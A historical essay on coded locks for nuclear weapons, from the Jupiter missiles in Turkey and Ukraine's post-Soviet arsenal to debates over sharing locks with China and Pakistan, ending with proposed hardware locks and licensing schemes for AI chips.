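A lock on a nuclear weapon usually has to hold only until troops recover the weapon. If the weapon is in another country whose government wants to keep it, recovering it could mean war, so the lock might have to hold for years against that state's engineers. American officials worried about this in Turkey from 1959 on. Russia faced the problem on a much larger scale after 1991, when newly independent Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory.

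### The Jupiter missiles in Turkey

The Jupiter was an American nuclear missile that could reach Moscow from Turkey. Turkish forces were in charge of the missiles and Americans kept custody of the warheads, probably with two keys as on the Thor missiles in Britain. Henry Owen, a State Department planner, opposed the deployment in early 1959. According to documents posted by the National Security Archive, he warned that the United States could not easily recall the missiles "if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power", and that Turkey would gain a lasting power to start a general war by firing them "in haste or error". The two governments signed an agreement that October anyway.

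Seven months later the Turkish army overthrew its government. Staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later told the State Department that General Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered all American nuclear weapons out of Turkey during the coup. Norstad denied it, saying that officers had only checked that their routine evacuation plans were up to date and that he had not known about the check at the time. On either account, the American plan for a coup was to remove the weapons, which in 1960 had no coded locks. Such locks might have made removal less urgent.

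The Jupiters were in place by October 1962, still without locks. Kennedy was about to announce a naval blockade of Cuba, and he thought the Soviet Union might respond to an American attack on the island by striking the Jupiter sites. He did not want the crews to mistake a limited strike for the start of a general war. On October 21, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, the Joint Chiefs received a memorandum in which Kennedy asked them to make sure that nobody would fire the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy without his authorization, even if Soviet forces attacked the sites with nuclear weapons. The chiefs opposed any further steps.

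Kennedy raised it again the next day, a few hours before he announced the blockade. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* recounts the exchange. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told him that the chiefs thought a new order would compromise their standing instructions, which already forbade any launch without a presidential order. But Nitze said the chiefs also believed that a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO required them to carry out the European Defense Plan immediately, "which is nuclear war". Kennedy insisted on a new order. Within an hour, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent NATO's commander an order for American custodians to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons if any attempt is made to fire them".

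The order was a poor substitute for a lock, because it relied on the custodians to stop a launch in time. Kennedy was also worried about the custodians themselves, since an American had to take part in any launch that followed the rules. If a headquarters outside Turkey had held an unlock code, neither the custodians nor the Turkish crews could have launched quickly without it, whatever they believed was happening.

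Under the White House plan, the Jupiters' locks were not due until June 1963. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force began dismantling the missiles that April, under a secret deal with the Soviet Union that had helped end the crisis. Some of the Jupiters may therefore never have had a lock.

### Greece and Turkey in 1974

Greece and Turkey both had American nuclear weapons on their territory in the summer of 1974, when they nearly went to war. On July 15 the military junta in Athens organized a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Thomas Reed's memoir reports that many of the weapons had no locks and that some local commanders wanted the weapons. Bellovin (2004) mentions an apparent "staredown" over the weapons between the army and the air force of one of the two countries, without saying which. American custodians could not count on the host government's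 help in a dispute like that, because they might not know who would be in charge the next day.

The Pentagon history *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank* describes the American response, but censors deleted the most important words. When Turkish troops landed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ordered an operation involving aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. He was probably having their nuclear weapons removed, since the surviving text contains the phrase "from surface-to-air missiles" and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told his British counterpart during the crisis that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured". The missiles were presumably Nike Hercules, which still had only mechanical combination locks in 1981.

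Schlesinger had reasons to hurry. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned that neither the Greek nor the Turkish government was likely to survive a humiliation over Cyprus. Greece had also commandeered an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them bound for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo. It might have been willing to seize American nuclear weapons too.

The concern returned a year later. Congress had cut off military aid to Turkey for using American equipment in the invasion, and Turkey had responded by closing American installations. In August 1975 General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Ford that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the weapons storage sites. If the American officer in charge of a site could not communicate with the outside, he had "the discretion to start shooting". Brown wanted to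 change those instructions except in an obvious raid. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government there had been some "mistake" and then getting the weapons out.

Turkey made no move against the weapons, and Brown said the Turks had acted very responsibly. But an American officer might have started a firefight with an ally because a few soldiers had strayed inside a fence. A strong lock would have given the officer more time to find out what the soldiers wanted, because they could not have used a locked weapon that day.

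### What Ukraine inherited

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. That figure comes from *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), a report by the Vienna research center VCDNP on a book by Mariana Budjeryn, who spent a decade studying Ukraine's nuclear disarmament.

Ukraine's share included 176 intercontinental missiles carrying 1,240 warheads, with six on each of the 130 SS-19s and ten on each of the 46 SS-24s. Ukraine also had more than 40 heavy bombers and several hundred nuclear cruise missiles for them, which brought the total number of strategic warheads to about 1,900. It had also held a few thousand shorter-range tactical weapons, but Russia had removed all of them by May 1992.

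Kyiv gradually took over much of the running of the units that held the strategic weapons. Under what it called "administrative control", it paid, housed and supplied the troops, made appointments and asked officers to swear loyalty to Ukraine. In July 1993 the Ukrainian parliament declared that the country owned the weapons.

Kyiv did not gain the power to launch the weapons on its territory. Under a December 1991 agreement, the Russian president was to use the former Soviet weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. But Ukraine had no key like the one Britain held for the Thor missiles, so its veto rested only on the agreement. *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports Budjeryn's view that the truth lies between two popular claims, that Russia would never have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine and that the weapons were never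 Ukraine's to give up. She stresses that Ukraine had neither operational control nor the nuclear fuel cycle it would have needed to sustain an independent arsenal.

### What the codes controlled

The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that the weapons could not have served as a deterrent because Ukraine could not launch the missiles or use the warheads. It quotes the official history of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which says that nobody denied Moscow's authority over launches. But according to the same passage, the "preplanned launch codes" were in the underground command centers of the rocket army, which had its headquarters and missile bases in Ukraine. Part of the barrier was therefore officers who would not act without an order from Moscow. Kyiv was already asking for those officers' loyalty, and it could replace the ones who refused.

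Ukraine probably could not have launched the missiles even with loyal officers. Blair, who studied both Soviet and American command, described blocking devices on Soviet strategic missiles that stayed closed until the General Staff in Moscow sent a code. Much like an American Minuteman crew after 1977, a crew in Ukraine could have turned its keys but would still have needed a code from outside. The stored codes were also for preplanned attacks, which did not include targets in the Soviet Union.

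Much less is certain about locks inside the warheads. Bellovin's Columbia University page cites two conflicting accounts. Reed wrote that the Soviet Union never had permissive action links and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". A former Soviet general, Anatoli Gribkov, implied that it had technical controls at some point. Both could be right if they had different weapons or years in mind. Whether the warheads had their own locks would have mattered to Ukraine, because a block in the launch equipment would not have protected a warhead that technicians had taken off its missile.

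### How long Ukraine would have needed

Published estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain operational control often fall between 12 and 18 months. These are educated guesses, because none is based on a public test of a Soviet lock, and there is no public record of Ukrainian engineers defeating one.

The estimates also depend on what "operational control" means, and 18 months may be reasonable for one meaning but badly wrong for another. Ukrainian troops might only have had to occupy the command posts and cut some cables to prevent a launch that Moscow had ordered. Detonating a single warhead would have required engineers to get past whatever lock and sensors it contained. Launching a missile at a target of Kyiv's choice would have required them to replace or bypass the blocking system and write a new flight program. A force that could survive an attack and retaliate would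 also have needed secure communications and years of upkeep.

Ukrainian factories had built the SS-24, and a design bureau in Kharkiv had developed guidance systems for Soviet missiles. This experience makes the estimates more plausible for the electronics in the missiles and launch centers. But the warheads came from laboratories and plants in Russia, so Ukrainian engineers would have known much less about any lock inside them.

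Ukraine had strategic warheads on its territory for about 53 months, from December 1991 to June 1996. If the estimate of 18 months is roughly right, it had nearly three times as long as it needed. So the locks can't fully explain why Ukraine never gained control of the weapons.

### Obstacles other than the locks

Even if Moscow had given Kyiv every code in 1993, the intercontinental missiles in Ukraine would still have been programmed for targets in the United States and allied countries. Such missiles are poorly suited to nearby targets, and Moscow is only about 1,000 kilometers from the bases in Ukraine. The bombers' cruise missiles were better suited to those distances, but Ukraine would have had to produce flight data for routes over Russia.

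Maintenance would have become a problem more slowly. Warheads contain parts that wear out, and the replacements came from Russia. The Cato Institute points out that even if Ukraine had gained command and control, it lacked the infrastructure to maintain the weapons safely. It might have had a usable arsenal for some years, then fewer and fewer reliable warheads. Building the plants it lacked would have been very expensive for a country where inflation passed 10,000 percent in 1993.

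Ukraine also faced strong diplomatic pressure to disarm. In 1990, before independence, it had announced that it intended not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia both pressed it to keep to that commitment, and American aid depended on its doing so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five nuclear-armed states and made no provision for a new one that had inherited its weapons. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn argues that Ukraine failed to change the terms of its disarmament because the treaty was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge. Shaw (2023), in *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament*, draws the broader lesson from Budjeryn's book that nuclear decisions have several causes, including domestic politics.

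The tactical weapons give a rough idea of what might have happened if the locks had been weaker. These weapons especially worried Western analysts because they were small and widely scattered, and some of the older types probably had poor locks or none. Weaker locks did not lead Ukraine to keep them, and it gave them up first. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the shipments to Russia in March 1992 and resumed them the following month, so he could use the weapons as leverage without being able to fire any of them. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine had been independent for only a few months, and many of its politicians later became more reluctant to disarm.

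Diplomacy and money probably did more than the locks to decide the outcome, but the locks made both more effective. Ukraine would have needed months of work before it could fire the missiles, at bases where some officers were still loyal to Moscow and might have reported the work. If it could have fired them on the day it became independent, American and Russian negotiators would have faced a nuclear power from the start.

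### American bombs at Incirlik

According to unofficial reports, the United States had about 50 B61 bombs at Incirlik air base in Turkey during the failed coup of July 2016. Turkey had no codes for the bombs, but it controlled the base's electricity and the surrounding territory. Woolf notes that after the coup attempt, the Turkish government arrested several high-ranking officers from the base and cut its power for nearly a week.

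Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated for the Los Angeles Times that about 130 people were fully dedicated to defending the weapons. They guarded a zone a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide. According to Woolf, quoted by the Belfer Center, the bombs were on racks in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, and each was about 12 feet long and hard to move without the right equipment.

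These obstacles would have seriously hindered a few plotters working under fire from American guards. But the Turkish government could have brought cranes, trucks and thousands of soldiers. It also had fighter aircraft, which might have supplied the altitude and speed that the bombs' sensors require before arming. The coded lock would have been the main remaining barrier to the government using a bomb.

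A lock would not have stopped someone who only wanted to wreck a weapon, because that requires no code. According to War on the Rocks, attackers could destroy one with a fairly large explosive charge that they brought with them. This might scatter plutonium over the base without a nuclear explosion.

The same worry came back in October 2019, during a dispute over Turkey's actions in Syria. President Erdogan had recently complained that other countries had nuclear weapons and Turkey did not, adding, "This I cannot accept." The National Security Archive found that Turkish interest in nuclear weapons went back at least to 1966, when an American diplomat reported that a general and a physics professor had asked a state research agency to help develop a bomb. The effort apparently made no progress.

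The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* argued in 2019 that officials had delayed withdrawing the bombs for so long that they now had to choose between nuclear security and abandoning Turkey. The locks may have made that delay easier to accept, because an official who believes that nobody can use the bombs without a code has less reason to risk offending the host by removing them. Schlesinger had faced the same diplomatic problem in 1975 with fewer locks to rely on, and he was ready to invent an excuse to remove the weapons.

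### Russian weapons in Belarus

Belarus returned its last Soviet missiles to Russia in 1996, but it has since agreed to host Russian nuclear weapons again. In March 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station tactical weapons there and keep control of them, and both governments later said that warheads had arrived. Analysts have tracked work on a probable storage site near Asipovichy in satellite images, but public evidence that it holds warheads is weaker than the official statements suggest. In December 2025 the two governments announced that the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads, had entered service in Belarus.

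The Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, has claimed a say in how the weapons would be used. Russia has not published details of their locks or of a Belarusian veto, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything besides Putin's word supports his claim. If Belarus and Russia fell out, Belarus would be in a weaker position than Ukraine was. Ukraine inherited whole missile bases and the troops who ran them, while Russia chose what to send to Belarus and can keep its own custodians with the warheads.

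### Time, leverage and fissile material

Russia and Ukraine both had bargaining power. Russia had the codes, which made the weapons much less useful to Ukraine, but it could not collect the warheads without Ukraine's consent or a war. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Ukraine received reactor fuel, American aid and, that December, written assurances about its security and borders. Russia violated those assurances in 2014. With working codes, Ukraine could probably have demanded more, and it might have kept the weapons.

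The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. The locks had held for as long as they were needed, but there is no evidence that Ukraine seriously tried to defeat them, so the case tells us little about how strong they were. It supports the claim that locks can delay a capable state while others negotiate, but not that they could have kept such a state out permanently.

The locks also did not change the uranium and plutonium inside the warheads, which the 1994 agreement treated as valuable in their own right. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia. Russia was to supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's power plants, partly to compensate Ukraine for the highly enriched uranium it was giving up.

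Ukraine could have tried to build a simpler bomb from the fissile material in the warheads, even if it could not unlock them or a tamper response had ruined them. Leaving the warheads locked in Ukraine would not have removed that risk, and the agreement required all of them to go back to Russia.

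## Whether to share the technology with other nuclear states

The United States could put locks on the bombs it kept in Turkey, but for weapons that other states had built, it could only help those states build their own locks. American officials considered helping the Soviet Union, France, China and Pakistan in this way. They gave some of the four advice, but there is no public record that they gave any of them a working lock.

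### The case for helping

During the Cold War, Americans had a direct interest in the Soviet Union locking its weapons, because locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet missile crew from launching without orders. An unauthorized detonation can kill as many people as an authorized one, and the country it hits may retaliate before anyone works out what happened.

Dan Caldwell, an American political scientist, made an early, detailed case for sharing the locks in the journal *Survival* in 1987. In 1993, Gregory Giles published an article on safeguarding undeclared nuclear arsenals. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, called these two articles the best arguments for sharing.

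Harold Agnew, whose memorandum had started the American program in 1961, was still arguing for sharing the technology in 2007. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told David Sanger and William Broad of the New York Times that November, and he mentioned India, Pakistan, China and Iran. Their article was reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007).

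One objection to including Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, is that an American promise to help every new nuclear state would make becoming one slightly more attractive. The financial benefit would be small, because locks cost very little compared with a weapons program. The political benefit could be larger, because a government under sanctions for building a bomb would gain the United States as a partner in securing it. When Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade it to give them up, and helping to lock them would have suggested that Washington expected Pakistan to keep them.

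### Telling the Soviet Union

In December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered the locks, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech. This way, he could explain the locks' purpose to Soviet officials without negotiating, handing over documents, or revealing how to build one.

American officials reportedly approached the Soviet Union directly in 1971. Accounts conflict on whether the Soviets were not interested or went on to develop a similar system. Both could be partly true, because Moscow could block launches centrally, as it did with the missiles that Ukraine inherited, without putting a lock in every warhead. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, an American analysis from after the Soviet collapse, reports that Russian weapons do not appear to have a lock as closely integrated with the warhead as the American one.

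It is therefore hard to credit American disclosure with any change in Soviet practice. Soviet leaders had their own reasons for keeping tight control of their weapons. But the speech did the United States very little harm, since knowing that a weapon has a coded lock is little help in opening it.

### France and "negative guidance"

American help to France was much more detailed, and secret. Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, revealed it in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1989. Former officials had told him that the Nixon administration began sharing information on ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons technology and weapons safety in 1973. According to History News Network, documents released since then date the start to 1970–71. Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace website, says the French initiated the contacts in December 1969.

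American law restricted what American scientists could tell the French, so they used a method called "negative guidance", or "20 questions". French scientists described how they were approaching a problem in warhead design, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so the Americans could convey a great deal without describing their own weapons. The method works only with a partner who already knows enough to propose sensible designs, as France did after a decade of nuclear testing.

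It is unclear how much of this help concerned coded locks. Later accounts often list France as an early recipient of help with the locks, but the available summaries of the documents refer to "nuclear safety", which in American usage usually means preventing accidents. In March 1971 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, sent the president a memorandum on possible aid with advanced computers, ballistic missiles and nuclear safety. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he suggested limited assistance with the computers and missiles. *Memorandum from John B. Walsh to the Secretary of Defense* (1974) reviewed the missile aid and the safety talks and described ways to expand the assistance.

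Nixon also wanted more than a safer French arsenal. The Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976* records that he cited an American interest in France and Britain having independent nuclear forces. The French case therefore shows how far Washington would go for an ally whose weapons it wanted to improve, but it is weak evidence of what Washington would do for a rival. William Burr of the National Security Archive told Seed Daily that the benefit to France was unclear because French records remained secret, though the French "kept asking for more". The United States and France agreed on official nuclear cooperation in 1996.

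### China's requests

China was interested in the locks by 1982, though its interest is usually dated to the early 1990s. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts that Agnew visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur that year as a private citizen, three years after leaving the government laboratory. His hosts let him walk through the test tunnels and asked him many questions about American weapons, most of which he did not answer. He brought home a request for help with permissive action links. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very shortsighted.

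The Clinton administration considered the question again in the 1990s and also refused. Sanger and Broad report that its experts feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and show the Chinese how American systems worked.

How much a lock reveals about a weapon depends on the lock's design. A country could describe one of the early add-on locks without revealing much about the warhead. The later locks would help another country most, but they are also the most dangerous to share, because they are buried among the weapon's vital parts and explaining one could mean explaining the weapon's layout.

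In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, arguing for cooperation with the Chinese weapons laboratories. They had concluded that China built its weapons mainly for reliability and kept them safe through procedures. The designs apparently did not ensure against a nuclear yield if the explosive went off at one point, and they did not use the newer explosives that are hard to set off by accident. According to Engelsberg Ideas, other visitors from Los Alamos found that neither safety nor security was a high priority, and that China relied on "politically reliable" guards.

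The 1994 paper also suggested that Russia might by then have helped China with locks. This was an opinion, and Hecker gives no direct evidence for it. If it was correct, the American refusals had not kept the technology from China, and the United States had lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

Hecker then visited the main Chinese weapons laboratory, in Mianyang, in October 1994. The Chinese scientists told his group that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without the visitors' knowledge, the laboratory conducted a test at Lop Nur. Hecker cites a recent history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile. China claimed that a test in July 1996 did serve safety, by demonstrating the less sensitive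 explosives. The same scientists were working on both safer and more capable weapons, so American officials had good reason to think that help with safety might also contribute to capability.

Hecker recommended including weapons safety in the cooperation and reported that his hosts were particularly interested in it, though their written list of topics did not include it. The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguards for nuclear material. American officials worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. In June 1998 the two sides held a joint demonstration in Beijing of ways to protect and account for nuclear material. Supporters hoped to build enough trust to move on to the weapons themselves, but a congressional investigation into Chinese acquisition of American technology,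 led by Representative Christopher Cox, ended those plans.

### What the law forbids

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives weaker grounds for refusing China than the Department of Energy's answer to Agnew implied. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The ban on help does not cover China, which counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it exploded a device in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. A lock is not a nuclear weapon, and giving China one would not have given it control over any weapon it did not already have.

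American practice supports this reading. The United States has exchanged weapon design information with Britain since 1958, including after both joined the treaty. If Article I prohibited all cooperation on weapons between nuclear states, that exchange would be illegal too.

Pakistan and India are in a different legal position. Neither joined the treaty, but the United States did, and its promises cover them. The treaty defines both as non-nuclear-weapon states because they first tested after its cutoff date, India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Under a strict reading, a lock is part of a finished weapon, so supplying locks to a country that is still building weapons helps it manufacture them. Under a permissive reading, the treaty is meant to stop countries from obtaining weapons, which Pakistan already has, and a lock would not help it make another. A lock might also serve the treaty's purpose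 by keeping a weapon away from terrorists.

The strict reading seems stronger for equipment that a country would build into new warheads, since the treaty forbids assistance "in any way", than for general advice about codes and procedures or a lock fitted to an existing weapon. State Department officials applied the strict reading to Pakistan in the debates of 1998 and 2001, while many government scientists favored sharing.

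The US Atomic Energy Act is a separate obstacle to sharing locks with any country, whether ally or rival. It restricts information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, which can easily include information about locks. The government may share such information with another country only under certain kinds of agreement. One kind covers improving an ally's weapons, but the ally must already have made substantial progress on its own and contribute to mutual defense. Britain meets these conditions, while China clearly did not.

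Officials can also declassify information if they decide that publishing it would not create undue risk. According to Sanger and Broad, the United States and Russia both declassified warhead information after the Cold War so they could work together on safety and security. Lewis mentions that in 1999, after a military coup in Pakistan, a friend of his argued for declassifying basic information about the locks. Agnew told the Times that it was "nonsense" for lawyers to say "it's classified."

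Classification is partly a choice, but anyone can read a declassified document, including a group that hopes to steal a weapon, whereas a secret agreement can limit the information to one government. The risk from publication is small for the general idea of a coded lock, which McNaughton had already made public, but much greater for the details of a protective skin.

### Pakistan and the fear of a hidden switch

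As the United States prepared to invade Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, some American officials feared that the Taliban would go after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Bush administration debated whether to offer Pakistan permissive action links. Government lawyers concluded that helping Pakistan's weapons program, even with protective equipment, would violate American and international law. Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the technology.

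The administration chose to provide other assistance through a secret program, and had spent less than $100 million on it by 2007. Much of the money went to fences, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material that left secure areas. The program is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' broad conclusion, since fences around nuclear weapons are protective equipment too. The administration may have distinguished between guarding a site and changing a warhead, but Sanger and Broad do not explain how it justified the program.

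Pakistani officials objected to American locks because they suspected that the technology might contain a "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. There is no evidence that American officials planned this, but the suspicion was technically reasonable because American engineers had built disabling codes into the locks on American weapons.

Inspecting the locks could reduce Pakistan's fear of hidden features but not remove it. A lock that let Washington disable a weapon remotely would need a receiver, which Pakistani engineers could look for. They would have more trouble finding an extra code that the maker had kept for itself, or a component designed to fail after several years. Only a recipient that understood every part of the lock could avoid trusting the supplier, and it would probably know enough to build its own.

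Even an honest supplier would know the lock's weaknesses. If American forces tried to seize Pakistani weapons, knowing exactly how the locks worked would help them. Pakistan had reason to consider this possibility. Dawn's *‘US develops plan for Pakistan N-weapons’* (2007) relayed a Washington Post report that the United States had contingency plans to safeguard the arsenal if extremists threatened to take it. A former American official admitted that Washington was not certain where all the weapons were.

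The same suspicion hampered the simpler assistance. Pakistan often would not show American officials where or how it used their equipment, because that could reveal where its weapons were and how much bomb fuel it was producing. A former official who worked on the program said, "you are never sure what you really accomplished." The problem would have been worse with American locks. McNamara had believed for decades that a code restrained American missile crews, and he had far better access to those missiles than any American would have had to Pakistan's.

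Pakistan's Foreign Office called the Times article distorted. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), the spokesperson said the cooperation consisted of "rudimentary training," ideas for better security, and basic equipment for detecting smuggled material at ports and other exits. He said Pakistan had set clear "red lines" to protect its own controls. Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts, since Pakistan did not want to appear dependent on the United States and American officials wanted credit for making the weapons safer.

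### Sharing principles instead of hardware

The experienced state can avoid these objections by explaining the principles of use control and letting the recipient build its own lock. That way it keeps its own design secret, and the recipient doesn't have to trust a foreign component. American officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had in the past shared ideas about weapon safeguards but not the technology.

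Published histories already describe some of the most useful principles, such as limiting the number of wrong guesses and keeping the code from the people the lock restrains. A state could also learn from American mistakes with the Minuteman code wheels.

However, an engineer cannot tell from general principles alone whether a particular lock is any good. Sandia understood the purpose of its first coded switch, but it discovered a serious flaw only when John Kane attacked it. A country that builds a lock from general advice needs its own skilled attackers, because it will not want to send the lock abroad for testing. Negative guidance could help, since the recipient could describe its design and ask whether it had overlooked anything. But doing so would reveal the design to a foreign government, which is much of what Pakistan wanted to avoid.

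The supplier also may never learn whether the recipient built a lock, fitted it to every weapon, or gave the codes to the units the lock was supposed to restrain. This is a reason to expect less from shared advice, but not a strong reason to withhold it, because the supplier gives up so little by sharing general principles.

### What Pakistan and India have built

Pakistani officials have said that their weapons have coded controls developed in Pakistan, but outsiders have not tested this claim. General Khalid Kidwai, who led the country's nuclear safety effort, acknowledged in late 2006 that Pakistan had received "international" help. Pakistan has not published how its codes work or who holds them. In November 2007 two American intelligence assessments concluded that the arsenal was safe under the conditions of the time. They covered guards, storage and politics as well as any locks, so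 they are not evidence that the locks are strong.

Less is public about India. In 2003 its government announced that only a political council led by the prime minister could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. By most accounts, India long relied on civilian scientists to keep the nuclear cores apart from the military's missiles and aircraft, an arrangement similar to the American system of the late 1940s. There is no authoritative public description of an Indian coded lock.

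Storing weapons unassembled is a strong form of use control. The most serious argument against sharing locks with a state that does this is that, once it trusts the locks, it may assemble its weapons, send them to more units and keep them on higher alert. The United States did something similar in 1962, when the prospect of locks made it easier for Kennedy to send more warheads to Europe.

Suppose a country keeps five weapons assembled, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an unauthorized detonation. The total risk is about 1 in 2,000 per year. A lock that makes such a detonation ten times less likely reduces the total to 1 in 20,000. But if the government then keeps 50 weapons assembled, the risk returns to 1 in 2,000, and with 100 it is twice what it was before the locks. The risk of accidents also grows with the number of assembled weapons, and a coded lock does not prevent accidents.

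This argument is weaker if the government will assemble and disperse its weapons anyway. Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometers, in 2011. The missile has to be near the front to be useful, so in a crisis Pakistan would have to choose between keeping the warheads in storage and sending them to units that an Indian attack might overrun or cut off. Pakistan adopted the missile for military reasons and did so without American locks.

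India has also been moving away from separation. In its 2025 yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170, and noted that India's newer missiles travel in sealed canisters and may be able to carry their warheads in peacetime. India's first nuclear missile submarine, the Arihant, completed what the government called a deterrence patrol in 2018. A submarine meant to retaliate has to carry complete weapons, so civilian scientists on shore cannot hold back the cores. Either the crew's procedures or a code from outside has to prevent an unauthorized launch, and India has not disclosed which it relies on.

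## What carries over to locks on AI chips

A company may use more than 100,000 specialized chips to train a leading AI model (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips and sells them around the world. After the sale, neither Nvidia nor the American government has a reliable way to control where the chips go or what they compute. Several groups of researchers have proposed hardware that would provide this control, and some of their designs resemble the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

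### How the proposed locks would work

Offline licensing is the chip lock most like a permissive action link (PAL). The chip works only while it has a valid license, a message that an authority has signed with its private key. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such an "operating license" in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

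Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip with thousands of small "security blocks" scattered through it. Each block does a minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it without recent authorization:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authorizer uses its private key to sign a license that is valid only for that number.
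3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working.

The allowance also drops to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license. Petrie chose a switch that turns itself off because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room. Unlike a PAL, which stays unlocked until custodians lock it again, this chip would relock itself. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

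A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could certify, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The processor might block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or so.

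If someone broke into the enclosure, a tamper response would erase the keys inside. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Location checks are simpler. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby, although a slow one does not prove it is far away. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports such checks, says the checks could locate a chip to within about 50 miles and would need only a software update.

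Hardware throttling would slow a chip without stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes doing this by restricting the chip's access to its own memory. In simulations, reducing a single resource to one-eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80 percent. Ma and Forzani want to restrain both people and the AI models running on the chip. They assume that neither can alter the hardware, so throttling would need separate protection against a buyer with the tools to modify a chip.

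### What exists in late 2026

Some commercial products already contain simpler versions of these mechanisms. CNAS (2024) notes that iPhones block unauthorized applications and that Google remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes location checks and periodic authorization for AI chips, notes that the H100 already has protected areas for confidential computing. The H100 can also count the operations it performs, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and an attacker could reach them through their firmware.

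That assessment comes from Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, who rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. Ansari classed on-chip metering, which includes both the security blocks and the guarantee processor, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread. If leading chip companies started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

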